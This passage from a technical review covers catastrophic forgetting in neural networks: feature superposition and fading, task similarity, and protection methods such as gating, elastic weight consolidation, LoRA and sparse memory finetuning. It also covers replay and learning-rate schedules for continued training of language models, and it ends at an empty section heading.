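In the best case that Masip and colleagues identify (first row), the two tasks use entirely different features, so the old features receive no gradient and do not change. In their worst case (last row), both tasks use a feature but give it opposite roles. The old readout then recovers almost none of the feature, though the feature's vector is longer than before and a new readout could recover it. A feature that is active but useless in the new task (third row) shrinks because keeping it does not reduce the new task's loss, and in a crowded layer the feature would lose capacity.

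Their simulations represented 80 features in 20 units over five tasks. When the tasks had no features in common, earlier tasks lost almost no accuracy. When the tasks shared all their features, earlier tasks lost 21% of their original accuracy if the features kept the same roles, 33% if the roles were opposite, and 36% if the old features were useless in the new task. Useless features were slightly more damaging than opposite roles, the predicted worst case.

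When the roles were identical, refitting the readouts removed almost all of the loss, because the features had become longer and the old readouts were returning values that were too large. When the roles were opposite, a loss of 16% remained after refitting, even though the features had gained both length and capacity. Masip and colleagues think the new task had rearranged the features, so crosstalk that used to cancel out no longer did.

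More readouts also increased forgetting. A feature that isn't useful for the new task is safe if it is perpendicular to every new readout, but each added readout can reduce the number of safe dimensions by one. In a 20-unit layer, five readouts can leave 15 safe dimensions, and 20 readouts can leave none.

### Weight decay and depth

The best case relies on two conditions that practical networks often don't meet. The first is that only the error changes the weights. Weight decay violates this by shrinking every weight a little at each step, and features absent from the new task have no gradient to restore them. If weight decay shrank an unused feature by 0.01% per step, about 37% of its length would remain after 10,000 steps.

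The other condition is that each feature has its own weights. This holds in the one-layer model, but with a second layer, every feature passes through the same second set of weights. When task B changes those weights, it also moves task A's features, in proportion to how much the two tasks' activity patterns overlap in the preceding layer. This is the linear-unit rule applied inside the network.

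When Masip and colleagues added layers, tasks with shared features lost far more capacity. Even tasks with no features in common now showed some forgetting, apparently because the old features had grown longer, so the old readouts gave values that were too high. The added layers were linear, so we don't know how far these results apply to ordinary deep networks. Masip and colleagues suspect that fading is the more likely damage in those networks, because keeping a feature's direction requires all the layers to stay coordinated, while a change in any one layer can weaken the feature.

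### A vision transformer learning five tasks

Masip and colleagues then looked for the same changes in a small vision transformer, which processes images. It had six layers of 128 units and learned CIFAR-10 two classes at a time, starting with dogs and trucks, with a separate readout for each pair. To follow features across the five tasks, they trained a crosscoder, a type of sparse autoencoder with one shared list of latents and a separate set of directions for each version of the model. They tracked the five latents that mattered most for each task.

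Accuracy on each task fell as the model learned later ones. The overlap between the tracked latents barely changed, but most of them became shorter. Weight decay can't explain the shrinkage, because the researchers had turned it off. The latents also stayed active in later tasks, where they had different roles. Several seemed to represent backgrounds such as asphalt and grass, which might help to tell a truck from a dog but appear in many kinds of photographs. This resembles the bad cases in the toy model, where a feature stays active but its old role no longer applies.

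To test whether misreading was the cause, they rebuilt each task's readout from the latents' new directions. Accuracy recovered for the first task, which shared features with the second (cats and cars), but only marginally for the others. They concluded that fading was the main cause. This is plausible, but the rebuilt readout was a fixed combination of crosscoder directions, and a readout trained on the changed activations might have recovered more. As with other sparse autoencoders, it is also uncertain whether the latents match the model's own features.

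When one readout had to distinguish all the classes, the latents shrank less and overlapped more. In this setting, training on new classes also teaches the model to give low scores to the old ones, which pushes active features away from the old readouts. Masip and colleagues describe both experiments as preliminary, so fading may not be the usual way large models forget.

### Weak features in crowded directions

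*Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* tests more directly whether overlapping features are the ones networks forget. It generates data from known features and trains a network to classify the data through a narrow layer. The 50 features had to fit into nine units in one version of the experiment and five in another. The paper measures each feature's strength R, the length of its direction, and its superposition S, the sum of the squares of the other features' projections onto that direction. It counts a fall in R as forgetting.

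Sparser features overlapped more, as in the toy models of superposition, but they didn't always fade more. The largest losses were among weak features that overlapped heavily. Strong features lost little even when they overlapped heavily, and at high strength the harm from overlap sometimes disappeared or slightly reversed. Features were also more fragile soon after they first appeared in training.

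This fits the account of Masip and colleagues better than the different vocabulary suggests. Substituting R and S into the formula for allocated capacity gives

C = R² / (R² + S)

With S = 1, a feature of strength 2 has a capacity of 0.8, and one of strength 0.5 has a capacity of 0.2. A weak, heavily overlapped feature is therefore one with low allocated capacity. The features that faded were those that shared their directions most.

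Every run used replay, so the results don't show what happens without it. Strong features may have survived partly because replay kept training the network on them. The measure of forgetting also ignores rotation, so a feature that kept its length but rotated away from its readout would count as retained. The link between strength, overlap and fading comes from fitting a flexible equation to the measurements. The equation's terms varied between runs, although the main pattern was stable.

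### Why moderately similar tasks can be the worst

Ramasesh and colleagues found that similarity between tasks sometimes reduced forgetting and sometimes increased it. A network that had learned to distinguish two kinds of object, such as ships and trucks, forgot less when its next task involved objects than when it involved animals. But when a network had first learned two animals and two objects together, later training on objects made it forget the original objects more than the animals. If overlap causes the damage, we might expect the most similar tasks to interfere most, but only the second result fits that expectation.

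They attributed the difference to what the network had learned from the first task. Training only on objects does not push a network to represent animals differently, so its patterns for the two overlap, and conflicting targets damage what it has learned. A network trained on both already represents them with separate patterns. To test this explanation, they trained networks on two classes plus a third category of assorted other images, which encouraged separate patterns. They then blended the images and labels of the first task with those of a second, and forgetting was worst for intermediate blends.

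A possible explanation comes from the linear unit, where damage depends on the overlap multiplied by the error on the new task. That error tends to shrink as the tasks become more alike. If the overlap is s and the error is 1 − s, the damage is s(1 − s), which is 0.09 at s = 0.1, 0.25 at s = 0.5 and 0.09 again at s = 0.9. Real tasks won't follow this formula exactly, but damage can peak at intermediate similarity whenever overlap rises and error falls as tasks become more alike.

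In *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) found such a peak in a model simple enough for them to predict its learning curves mathematically. A "student" network with two hidden units learned to imitate two "teacher" networks in turn, each with one hidden unit. The student forgot most when the teachers' input weights were moderately similar, although it had enough units to learn both. Lee and colleagues suggest that very different teachers were easier to learn with separate units.

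They also separated feature similarity from readout similarity. Telling odd digits from even ones and telling small digits from large ones could use the same features with different readouts. Counting blue squares and counting red circles need different features but could use the same readout. In wide networks, forgetting usually peaked at an intermediate level of either kind of similarity when the other was held constant. Tasks with different features and identical readouts had the lowest peak forgetting during training, but identical tasks had the least forgetting by the end, after some temporary forgetting. *Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning* (2024) makes the same distinction in a linear model.

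The peak doesn't always occur. Lee and colleagues mention an analysis by Doan and colleagues (2020) in which forgetting increased with task similarity. The analysis covered networks whose first layer hardly changes during training, so these networks can't learn new features to keep the tasks apart.

### The trade between transfer and interference

The overlap that causes interference can also speed up new learning. *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (Holton, Braun and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects in about 300 people and in a matching neural network for each person. The people and networks first learned where six plants grew on a circular map in summer and in winter. One rule linked the two seasons, such as "winter is 120 degrees clockwise from summer". They then learned six new plants, with a rule that was the same, shifted by 30 degrees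 or shifted by 180 degrees, before returning to the first six.

With the 30-degree shift, the networks did well at first on the new plants, but applied the new rule to the old plants when they returned to them. With the 180-degree shift, they did badly at first on the new plants, but later went back to the old rule without interference. The networks' internal activity explained the difference, because similar rules shared the same dimensions and opposite rules used separate ones.

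Each plant had its own input unit, so the inputs for the old and new plants did not overlap. In a single linear layer, learning about the new plants could not have affected what the network knew about the old ones. All the transfer and interference came from the hidden layer, where the network had learned to give different plants overlapping patterns.

Opposite roles were very damaging in Masip and colleagues' model, where the data fixed which features were active. Opposite rules were harmless here because Holton's networks could form new patterns for the new plants, and did so when the conflict was large enough.

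People showed the same trade-off in a milder form. They started more accurately after the 30-degree shift than after the 180-degree one, but were more likely to use the wrong rule when they returned to the first plants. The difference in starting accuracy was about 0.8 for the networks and about 0.2 for people. Some people, whom Holton and colleagues call "lumpers", applied one rule to all the plants, learned the second set faster and suffered more interference. "Splitters" avoided interference and were better at remembering details of individual plants, but were worse at applying the rule to a plant they hadn't been taught. The researchers reproduced both types in networks by changing the size of the initial weights. Lumper networks learned compact patterns that reflected the shared rule, while splitter networks kept the plants distinct.

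Shared structure can hinder learning even when learners don't have to remember an earlier task. In *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* (Menghi, Johnston and colleagues, 2025), 54 people learned two tasks in alternation. Those whose tasks had the same underlying structure were right 60% of the time during training, compared with 67% for those whose tasks had different structures. The gap was no longer significant in a later test. Brain recordings suggested that the same-structure group initially represented the two tasks in similar ways and separated them with practice. Neural networks trained on similar tasks also took longer to separate them.

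### Does superposition itself cause forgetting?

Two inputs can produce overlapping activity either because they contain the same features or because their different features have overlapping directions. Writing each activation pattern as a sum of features makes the two sources visible:

a(x)·a(x′) = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ(x) fⱼ(x′) (φᵢ·φⱼ)

The terms with i = j come from features that both inputs contain, and the terms with i ≠ j come from overlap between different features. The i ≠ j terms vanish if all the directions are perpendicular, so training on one set of features can disturb a readout for a completely different set only if there is superposition. In the recipe example, perpendicular directions would have left the output for French texts unchanged, so superposition caused the forgetting in that small case.

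Forgetting can happen without superposition. The single feature in the table above lost almost all of its value on the old readout, even though the layer held no other feature. Shared features also pass on far more of each change than superposition does. Random directions in a layer of 4,096 units typically overlap by about 1/64, so correcting the readout of one feature changes the reading of an unrelated one by only about 1.6% as much. Many of these small changes would cancel, as Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart expected in 1986, but not all of them. After 10,000 independent corrections of equal size, they would typically add up to about 1.6 times a single correction. Superposition could therefore do serious damage over a long period of training, even if each step had very little effect.

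It is much less clear whether crowding causes forgetting in practice. If crowding were the main problem, wider networks should forget less. Ramasesh and colleagues found that width made little difference over roughly a tenfold range of parameters, but Masip and colleagues cite several later studies in which wider networks did forget less. Width is an imperfect test because changing it also changes how far the weights move during training, and because features can share units by chance even when there is plenty of room.

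The evidence fits the view that superposition makes forgetting possible between unrelated tasks, while the amount of forgetting depends on how strong the old features are and how the new task uses them. A direct test would train networks on the same sequence of tasks without replay, varying only the overlap between feature directions and keeping the features' initial strength the same. Refitting the readouts afterwards would show how much of any extra forgetting was permanent.

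## Can earlier abilities be protected by separating or shielding units?

Several methods prevent most forgetting in small networks by giving tasks separate units, keeping tasks in separate directions across the same units, or holding in place the weights that old tasks rely on. In large language models, the common methods restrict what new training can change, which reduces forgetting but often slows new learning. Protecting old tasks can also stop the network from using what it learned on them to help with new ones.

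### Evolved modules

A penalty on connections made evolved networks more modular in the experiments described earlier. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015) tested whether such networks also forget less. Each network controlled a simulated animal that had to learn which of four summer foods were poisonous, then do the same for four winter foods. The five-day seasons alternated for three years, so an animal did better if it still knew the summer foods when summer returned. Evolution shaped the wiring over 20,000 generations, but the poisonous foods changed at random between lifetimes, so every animal had to learn them during its life.

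Networks selected for both good performance and few connections reached a median score of 0.94, compared with 0.78 for networks selected for performance alone. A perfect score was 1, and a network that ate everything would score 0.5. To check that better memory explained the difference, Ellefsen and colleagues repeated the evolution but reset the learned weights to random values after every season. Both groups then scored 0.91. This was an improvement for the networks selected for performance alone, presumably because old learning had been interfering with new learning.

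The connection penalty helped the networks remember, but modularity may not be the reason. The penalized networks were only slightly more modular than the others (a median Q of 0.25 compared with 0.20), but they had fewer than half as many connections. Performance correlated more closely with having few connections than with modularity, and Ellefsen and colleagues acknowledge that sparse wiring could itself reduce forgetting. The module they looked for also separated the reward signals from the foods rather than summer from winter, and only 31% of the penalized networks had it.

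The networks also needed units that could turn learning up or down at particular connections. Without these units, the scores were only 0.72 with the penalty and 0.70 without it. Separate modules don't protect an old skill if learning continues in all of them.

### Giving each task its own random set of units

Researchers can also impose separation directly by silencing units. Masse, Grant and Freedman (2018), in *Alleviating catastrophic forgetting using context-dependent gating and synaptic stabilization*, chose a random 80% of the hidden units for each task and set their activity to zero whenever the network trained or was tested on that task. A silenced unit passes nothing forward and receives no gradient, so the weights into and out of it don't change.

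The network had two hidden layers of 2,000 units, and each task used 400 units per layer. A unit that is active in one task has a 20% chance of being active in another, so two tasks share 400 × 0.2 = 80 units per layer on average. The overlap is smaller for weights between the hidden layers, because these change only if the units at both ends are active. Each task uses 400 × 400 = 160,000 of these weights, and two tasks share about 80 × 80 = 6,400 of them, or 4%. The method doesn't silence inputs or outputs, so the overlap is still 20% for the weights that connect to them.

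The test, permuted MNIST, was a sequence of 100 tasks that used the same handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. Without protection, average accuracy fell from 98.5% on a single task to 52.5% after ten and 19.1% after 100. With gating, it was still 97.1% after ten tasks but fell to 61.4% after 100.

The overlap calculation helps explain this decline. Random subsets protect a task well from any one later task but not from a long sequence of them. The chance that nine later tasks all avoid a given weight between the hidden layers is 0.96⁹, or about 69%. For 99 later tasks, it is 0.96⁹⁹, or less than 2%.

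With only two tasks, researchers can avoid overlap completely. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* describes a network in which every hidden unit was biased to be active in one task and silent in the other. The network no longer forgot the first task after training on the second.

### Storing several models in different directions

Tasks can also use all the same units without much interference if their activity patterns are nearly perpendicular. Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019), in *Superposition of many models into one*, achieved this by transforming the inputs to each layer differently for each task. In the simplest version, each task has a key, which is a random list of +1s and −1s with one entry for every input to the layer. The layer computes

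y = W(c ⊙ x)

where c is the key and ⊙ means multiplying matching entries.

In the single linear unit described earlier, a training step on input b changes the output for input a in proportion to their overlap, a·b, which is the sum of the products aⱼbⱼ. Keys give each product a random sign. Suppose two tasks receive the same input, a vector of length 1 with 2,048 entries of equal size. The overlap is 1 without keys, but with keys most of the products cancel and the typical overlap is 1/√2048, or about 0.02.

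We can also describe this as storing several models in one set of weights. If C₁ is the transformation for task 1 and W₁ the weights that the task needs, the stored weights are

W = W₁C₁⁻¹ + W₂C₂⁻¹ + …

and applying C₁ retrieves

WC₁ = W₁ + W₂C₂⁻¹C₁ + …

The first term is the model for task 1, and the others are noise. In the version with random signs, C₁ multiplies each input by its entry in the key. In the most general version, C₁ is a random rotation.

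Cheung and colleagues call this "superposition", but it differs from feature superposition. Their method stores whole sets of weights and retrieves one set at a time, using a key that someone supplies. In feature superposition, training finds a direction for each feature, and later layers have to separate several active features without a key. Both rely on the large number of nearly perpendicular directions in a high-dimensional space. A model stored by Cheung and colleagues' method could also have features in superposition.

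A network with 2,048 units per hidden layer learned 50 permuted-digit tasks in sequence and kept almost all its accuracy on the first. Accuracy on the ten most recent tasks averaged 97.6% with random signs and 61.8% with normal training. Smaller networks forgot more, as we would expect if the noise is larger in fewer dimensions.

The method can also hold only a limited number of tasks. If each task's inputs vary along 100 dimensions, a layer with 2,048 inputs has room for only 20 tasks without overlap. More tasks can fit if some noise is acceptable, but the noise grows with every task. General rotations reduced forgetting most in a small network, but storing them takes about as many extra parameters as training a separate network for each task. Random signs need only one extra number per input for each task.

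### Protecting important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) lets tasks share units but makes it costly to change the weights that matter most to old tasks. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, trained a network on task A, recorded its weights, and then trained it on task B with the loss

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

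Here L_B is the loss on task B, θᵢ is a weight, θ*ᵢ is its value after task A, and λ sets how strongly to protect task A. The Fisher information Fᵢ measures the weight's importance by estimating how sharply task A's loss would rise if the weight changed. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, and pulls harder on more important weights.

Suppose two weights are both 0 after task A, with importances of 10 and 0.1, and task B needs them to add up to 1. If both weights move to 0.5, task A's loss rises by about ½(10 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.25) = 1.26. EWC's penalty is smallest when the important weight moves to 0.01 and the other to 0.99, which raises the loss by only 0.05. But if both weights have an importance of 10, the smallest possible rise is 2.5, with both weights at 0.5. EWC therefore works well when the new task can use weights that the old tasks don't need, but when every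 suitable weight is important, the network has to forget something or learn the new task less well.

EWC also scores each weight separately, which works poorly for features spread over many units. In the earlier example of rotated features, the French direction was (0.71, 0.71). If task A depends only on this feature, adding any multiple of (−0.71, 0.71) to its readout weights does not change the output for French. But EWC scores the two weights as equally important, so it penalizes this harmless change as much as a change of the same size along (0.71, 0.71), which does change the output.

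Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that a network trained with EWC could learn several permuted-digit tasks with little forgetting. Protecting all weights equally also reduced forgetting, but it kept the network from learning the next task properly. In a harder test, a network trained on ten Atari games in turns, and each game contributed at most one point to its total score. With normal training, the total stayed below one point because the network never retained more than one game. With EWC, it learned to play several. This system also replayed recent experience within each game and had a few parameters specific to each game, so EWC wasn't the only protection. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed on permuted and rotated digits that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and slightly impairs new learning.

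The main weakness of elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is that accuracy falls as the number of tasks grows. Masse and colleagues found that average accuracy with EWC was 95.3% after ten permuted-digit tasks but 70.8% after 100. Each finished task adds its own penalty for changing weights, so the network gradually runs out of weights it can change freely and becomes less accurate on each new task.

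Gating and EWC work much better together than separately. The table shows average accuracy after all 100 tasks.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No protection | 19.1% |
| Gating | 61.4% |
| EWC | 70.8% |
| EWC with a task label as an extra input | 87.3% |
| EWC with a task label and five separate subnetworks | 91.4% |
| EWC with gating | 95.4% |

Gating means that fewer tasks depend on each weight, so fewer penalties for changing it build up. With synaptic intelligence, a similar method that estimates each weight's importance during training, adding gating reduced the average importance of the first layer's weights from 0.79 to 0.22. The weights between the hidden layers moved almost seven times as far with gating as without it while the network learned the 100th task. After 500 tasks, accuracy was 90.7% with gating and 54.9% without it.

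However, much of the improvement over EWC alone may come from telling the network which task it is doing. Adding a task label raised accuracy by 16.5 points, about two-thirds of the gain from gating. Permuted digits are also an easy test for methods that separate tasks, because shuffling the pixels removes most of what the early layers could reuse. A method therefore loses little by giving up transfer.

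### Adapters and sparse updates in language models

A common way to restrict changes to a language model is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes an existing weight matrix W and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices, A and B, so that the layer computes

(W + AB)x

up to a scaling factor. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, A has 16 columns and B has 16 rows, so together they have only 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many.

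The adapter depends on the input x only through the 16 weighted sums in Bx, so an input perpendicular to all 16 rows of B produces the same output as before. This limits interference, but the basic method doesn't prevent the adapter from using directions that old abilities also need.

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full finetuning, which changes all the weights. They used each method to continue training the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model, on up to 20 billion tokens of either code or mathematical text. The table shows accuracy on new programming or mathematics problems, and average accuracy on three older tests of common sense and science.

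| Training material | New ability, full finetuning | New ability, LoRA | Old abilities, full finetuning | Old abilities, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 61.6% |

These adapters had a rank of 256, which is high for LoRA. For code, LoRA preserved more of the old abilities but needed about five times as much data to match an early score from full finetuning. For mathematics, it learned much less than full finetuning and preserved hardly any more of the old abilities, though these results come from slightly different points in training. When Biderman and colleagues instead trained the model on programming questions and answers, a rank-256 adapter matched full finetuning on new problems and caused less forgetting.

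*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less than full finetuning even when both fitted the new task equally well, so learning less doesn't fully explain why LoRA forgets less. But with large learning rates, LoRA sometimes forgot more. The LoRA models that forgot more also had many "intruder dimensions", which are strong directions in the weight matrices that the original model didn't have.

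An adapter can also use EWC's kind of protection. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that models trained with plain LoRA still lost substantial earlier ability. Penalizing changes to weights according to the weights' estimated importance to earlier material improved retention by about four percentage points. A stronger penalty reduced forgetting further but made the model learn more slowly or learn less. The method estimates importance from a sample that stands in for the model's original training data, and broader samples gave better protection.

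Sparse memory finetuning is more selective about which inputs an update affects. It uses memory layers, which contain a large table of slots, only a few of which are retrieved for each input. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) trains only the slots most specific to the new material and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. It selects these slots using TF-IDF, a score from document search that is high for slots used often for the new material but rarely elsewhere.

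For example, suppose one slot accounts for 5% of retrievals on the new text and appears in 90% of batches of ordinary text, while another accounts for 2% of retrievals and appears in 1% of ordinary batches. The standard formula multiplies a slot's share of retrievals by the logarithm of how rare the slot is in ordinary text, which gives 0.05 × ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.005 for the common slot and 0.02 × ln(100) ≈ 0.09 for the rare one. Training would therefore change the rare slot, although it is retrieved less often on the new text.

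On factual questions, sparse memory finetuning balanced learning and forgetting better than either LoRA or full finetuning. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* notes that looking facts up in documents is a natural alternative for such questions.

*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to already trained models. With sparse updates, the model learned quickly and forgot very little on two sets of factual questions. Full finetuning taught it little and severely damaged its ability to solve math word problems. The paper also tests choosing slots by KL divergence, a measure of the difference between probability distributions. This method improved retention when the new material gave only a weak learning signal. These successes mainly concern facts, and it's less clear whether changing a few slots could teach a model a broad skill such as programming.

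### When does a modular network forget less?

Separating tasks helps only if a single network would otherwise forget them, and whether it forgets can depend on the size of its initial weights. In "lazy" learning, the initial weights are large, and the hidden layer's activity patterns stay close to their random starting point and typically vary along many dimensions. In "rich" learning, the initial weights are small, and training builds patterns that emphasize what the task needs, usually in fewer dimensions. Korte, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) describe lazy learning as a random expansion of the input and rich learning as the discovery of structured features in *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?*

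A later version of the study, *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (Korte, Adriano and colleagues, ICML workshop, 2026), used Holton and colleagues' plant experiment, treating the two sets of plants as two tasks. The researchers compared a recurrent network of 50 units with one divided into two modules of 25 units, with each module receiving the plants from only one task. To move between the two regimes, they multiplied the initial weights by factors from 0.001 to 2.

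With large initial weights, the single network and the modular network retained the first task about equally well. With small initial weights, the single network forgot more, especially when the two tasks had very different rules, while the modular network remained accurate. This pattern held for several network sizes and depths, and when the modules had up to half of the possible connections between them. The modular network's advantage was smaller when both modules received all the inputs, so sending each task to its own module seems to matter more than completely separating the wiring.

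The modular network's design almost guarantees that it won't forget the first task. While it trains on the second task, the first task's module receives no input and has no bias, so its activity is zero and neither its internal weights nor its readout weights can change. The two tasks share only the output biases. The comparison therefore mostly shows how much the single network forgets in each regime.

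The single network may forget so little in the lazy regime because each plant has its own inputs, which large random weights turn into nearly unrelated activity patterns. Two random patterns across 50 units typically overlap by about 1/√50, or 0.14. In the rich regime, training can create much more overlap.

Korte and colleagues also report that, in the rich regime, the modular network represents similar tasks along similar directions and dissimilar tasks along more separate ones. This is hard to reconcile with their design, because if each task activates only its own module, the two sets of patterns use different units and must always be perpendicular. They also give two different descriptions of how they grouped the patterns before measuring the angles. The result on forgetting is more convincing, although they acknowledge that the size of the initial weights affects other aspects of training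 as well as the number of dimensions.

### Transfer and the need to know the task

Separating tasks to prevent forgetting also prevents transfer between them. When Korte and colleagues' modular network starts the second task, its second module has learned nothing from the first task, even if both tasks follow the same rule. Random gates and keys have a similar drawback because they separate related tasks as much as unrelated ones. Cheung and colleagues partly avoided this when training on gradually rotating images by keeping the same key for 100 steps at a time, so images at similar angles shared a model. In other settings, someone would have to decide which tasks are similar enough to share a key.

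EWC allows tasks to share more weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that two very similar tasks depended on the same weights throughout the network. Two tasks with very different pixel arrangements used largely separate weights in the early layers but still shared weights near the output, where both needed the same digit labels.

Gating, keys and separate modules also require the current task to be identified, both in training and in use. According to van de Ven and colleagues, continual-learning methods that process each task differently often assume that the task is always clear. When it isn't, the system needs another way to identify it, which has proved difficult. Kirkpatrick and colleagues managed this for Atari games with a separate component that recognized each game from what appeared on the screen. Supplying the correct label instead improved the results only modestly. But Atari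 games look very different from one another, while the boundaries between language tasks are less clear. A single request might involve French, arithmetic and a recipe, so no single task label would fit. Memory layers are a more natural fit for such requests because each input retrieves its own slots and can draw on several kinds of knowledge at once.

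## Which training schedules keep earlier abilities?

Mixing some of the earlier training data into later training is the most dependable way to keep earlier abilities without changing a network's structure. In language models, a small share of old text often prevents most of the loss. Lower learning rates also help. Training a model on its own answers can help too, but researchers disagree about how reliably it does.

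### Why interleaving works

When a batch contains both old and new examples, gradient descent averages their gradients, so each step depends on both. If some setting of the weights works for both tasks, training can converge to it.

In the earlier example, training the readout for French texts on recipes alone halved its output for French texts. Training on both together moves its weights to (1, −1), which is correct for both. Training on recipes alone never reached these weights because it stopped at the first setting that had no error on recipes. Alternating long blocks of French texts and recipes also converges to these weights. After successive blocks of recipes, the output for French texts is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, so each round halves the error.

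If a share λ of the training data is replay, the network minimizes

(1 − λ)L_new + λL_old

In the French example, both losses can reach zero together, so even 1% of French texts would eventually lead to (1, −1). Replay helps much less when the tasks directly conflict. Suppose the best value of a weight is 0 for the old task and 1 for the new task, and both losses are squared errors. If λ is the share of replay, the best compromise is 1 − λ, so 5% replay leaves the weight at 0.95, which is nearly useless for the old task. A small share of replay can therefore work well only if training can find weights that suit both tasks.

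Replay owes much to the theory of complementary learning systems, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly published in 1995. In this theory, the hippocampus records new experiences quickly, using sparse patterns that overlap little. The neocortex learns slowly, using overlapping patterns, which help it generalize. The hippocampus reactivates recent memories over time, so the cortex can learn them gradually, interleaved with older ones.

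### Blocked practice in people

People sometimes learn better when they practise one task at a time. Flesch and colleagues (2018) taught people to sort pictures of trees by how leafy they were in one context and how branchy they were in another. People who practised one rule at a time did better on a later mixed test than people who practised both rules together. Neural networks did worse when trained on one rule at a time, because they forgot the first rule while training on the second.

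*Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* reproduced the human result with a "sluggish" task signal, which carries over from one trial to the next. If the tasks alternate quickly, the signal blurs them together. Training in blocks keeps the signal correct for long stretches, and gating stops the second task from overwriting the first.

*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that people tend to benefit from training in blocks when a short rule describes the task, and from interleaving when no such rule exists. It compares people with networks that can learn either from examples in their current input or by changing their weights. Only learning by changing weights can overwrite old weights, and the networks benefit from interleaving when they learn this way. The human results are therefore a poor reason to train a network's weights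 in blocks.

### Continuing to pre-train a language model

Pre-training, the first and longest stage of training a language model, teaches it to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text. When new text becomes available, developers can start again with all the data or continue from the existing model, which takes much less compute. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues tested ways to continue without losing earlier abilities. They first trained models with 405 million and about 10 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English dataset. They then trained both sizes on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English dataset. In a separate test, they trained the smaller model on 200 billion tokens of German web text instead.

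The first experiments varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In pre-training, the rate usually rises briefly (warming) and then falls gradually (decay), in this case to a tenth of its maximum. A model that continued at the low final rate forgot the least but also learned the least German. Raising the rate to its old maximum and letting it fall again improved learning on both new datasets but also caused more forgetting. A lower maximum reduced both effects, while the length of the warming period made no lasting difference.

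They then added replay while keeping the total number of tokens constant, so 5% replay meant 5% less new text. The table shows the results for German. Before the German training, the model's loss on the old English data was 2.17.

| Training | Loss on English | Loss on German | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| 1% replay | 2.83 | 1.12 | 1.97 |
| 5% replay | 2.57 | 1.12 | 1.85 |
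| 10% replay | 2.46 | 1.13 | 1.80 |
| 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| 50% replay | 2.24 | 1.22 | 1.73 |
| Both datasets from scratch | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

With 1% replay, the English loss rose less than half as much as it did without replay, and the German loss barely changed. That run replayed 2 billion tokens of English, less than 1% of the model's original training data, which suggests that replay mostly maintains what the weights already hold rather than training it in again. With 25% replay, the model needed 200 billion further tokens to match the average loss of a model trained from scratch on 500 billion tokens from both datasets.

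Moving from one English dataset to another caused less forgetting and needed less replay. The smaller model's loss on the old data rose from 2.17 to 2.44 without replay, but only to 2.23 with 5% replay. The larger model's loss rose from 1.75 to 1.98 without replay and to 1.79 with 5% replay. The right share of replay therefore depends on how different the new data is. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend comparing several shares in short trial runs, because the differences appear early.

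The new material itself also needs to be mixed. Training a model on SlimPajama one subject area at a time gave poor results.

They also found that raising the learning rate can itself cause forgetting. They proposed schedules that instead hold the rate at a fairly high constant value across datasets and lower it only when somebody needs a finished model. The AI company DeepSeek used a similar approach. It trained a version of its model, saved before the learning rate decayed, on 6 trillion more tokens with 30% replay. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, this greatly improved the model's programming while preserving most of its ability in ordinary language.

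### Replay during fine-tuning

People who fine-tune a pre-trained model for a narrower purpose often lack its original training data, so recent work looks for substitutes, such as text that the original model generates. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) shows that training on such text amounts, on average, to penalizing the difference between the old and new models' predictions. The paper concludes that learning a new task need not cause forgetting if the loss includes past data and the model has enough spare capacity. In its experiments, low-rank adapters (LoRA) learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. This contradicts the finding of Biderman and colleagues that LoRA forgets less, and suggests that limiting the size of an update cannot replace a training signal that indicates what to keep.

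*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also found severe forgetting with ordinary LoRA training. It combined approximate replay with a penalty on changes in the model's predictions. With a weak penalty, the model learned the new task as well as before and forgot less than a seventh as much on average. A penalty ten times as strong almost eliminated forgetting but slightly impaired new learning.

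*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) makes a more pessimistic prediction. In its mathematical model, a network divides its output between old and new behaviour, and supervised training with a share λ of old examples leaves it with exactly a share λ of old behaviour. With 5% replay, only 5% of the output would be old behaviour. Practical models can do better because the input often indicates which behaviour is appropriate. For example, the text a model is given usually shows whether it should continue in English or German.

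### Can too much pre-training make a model fragile?

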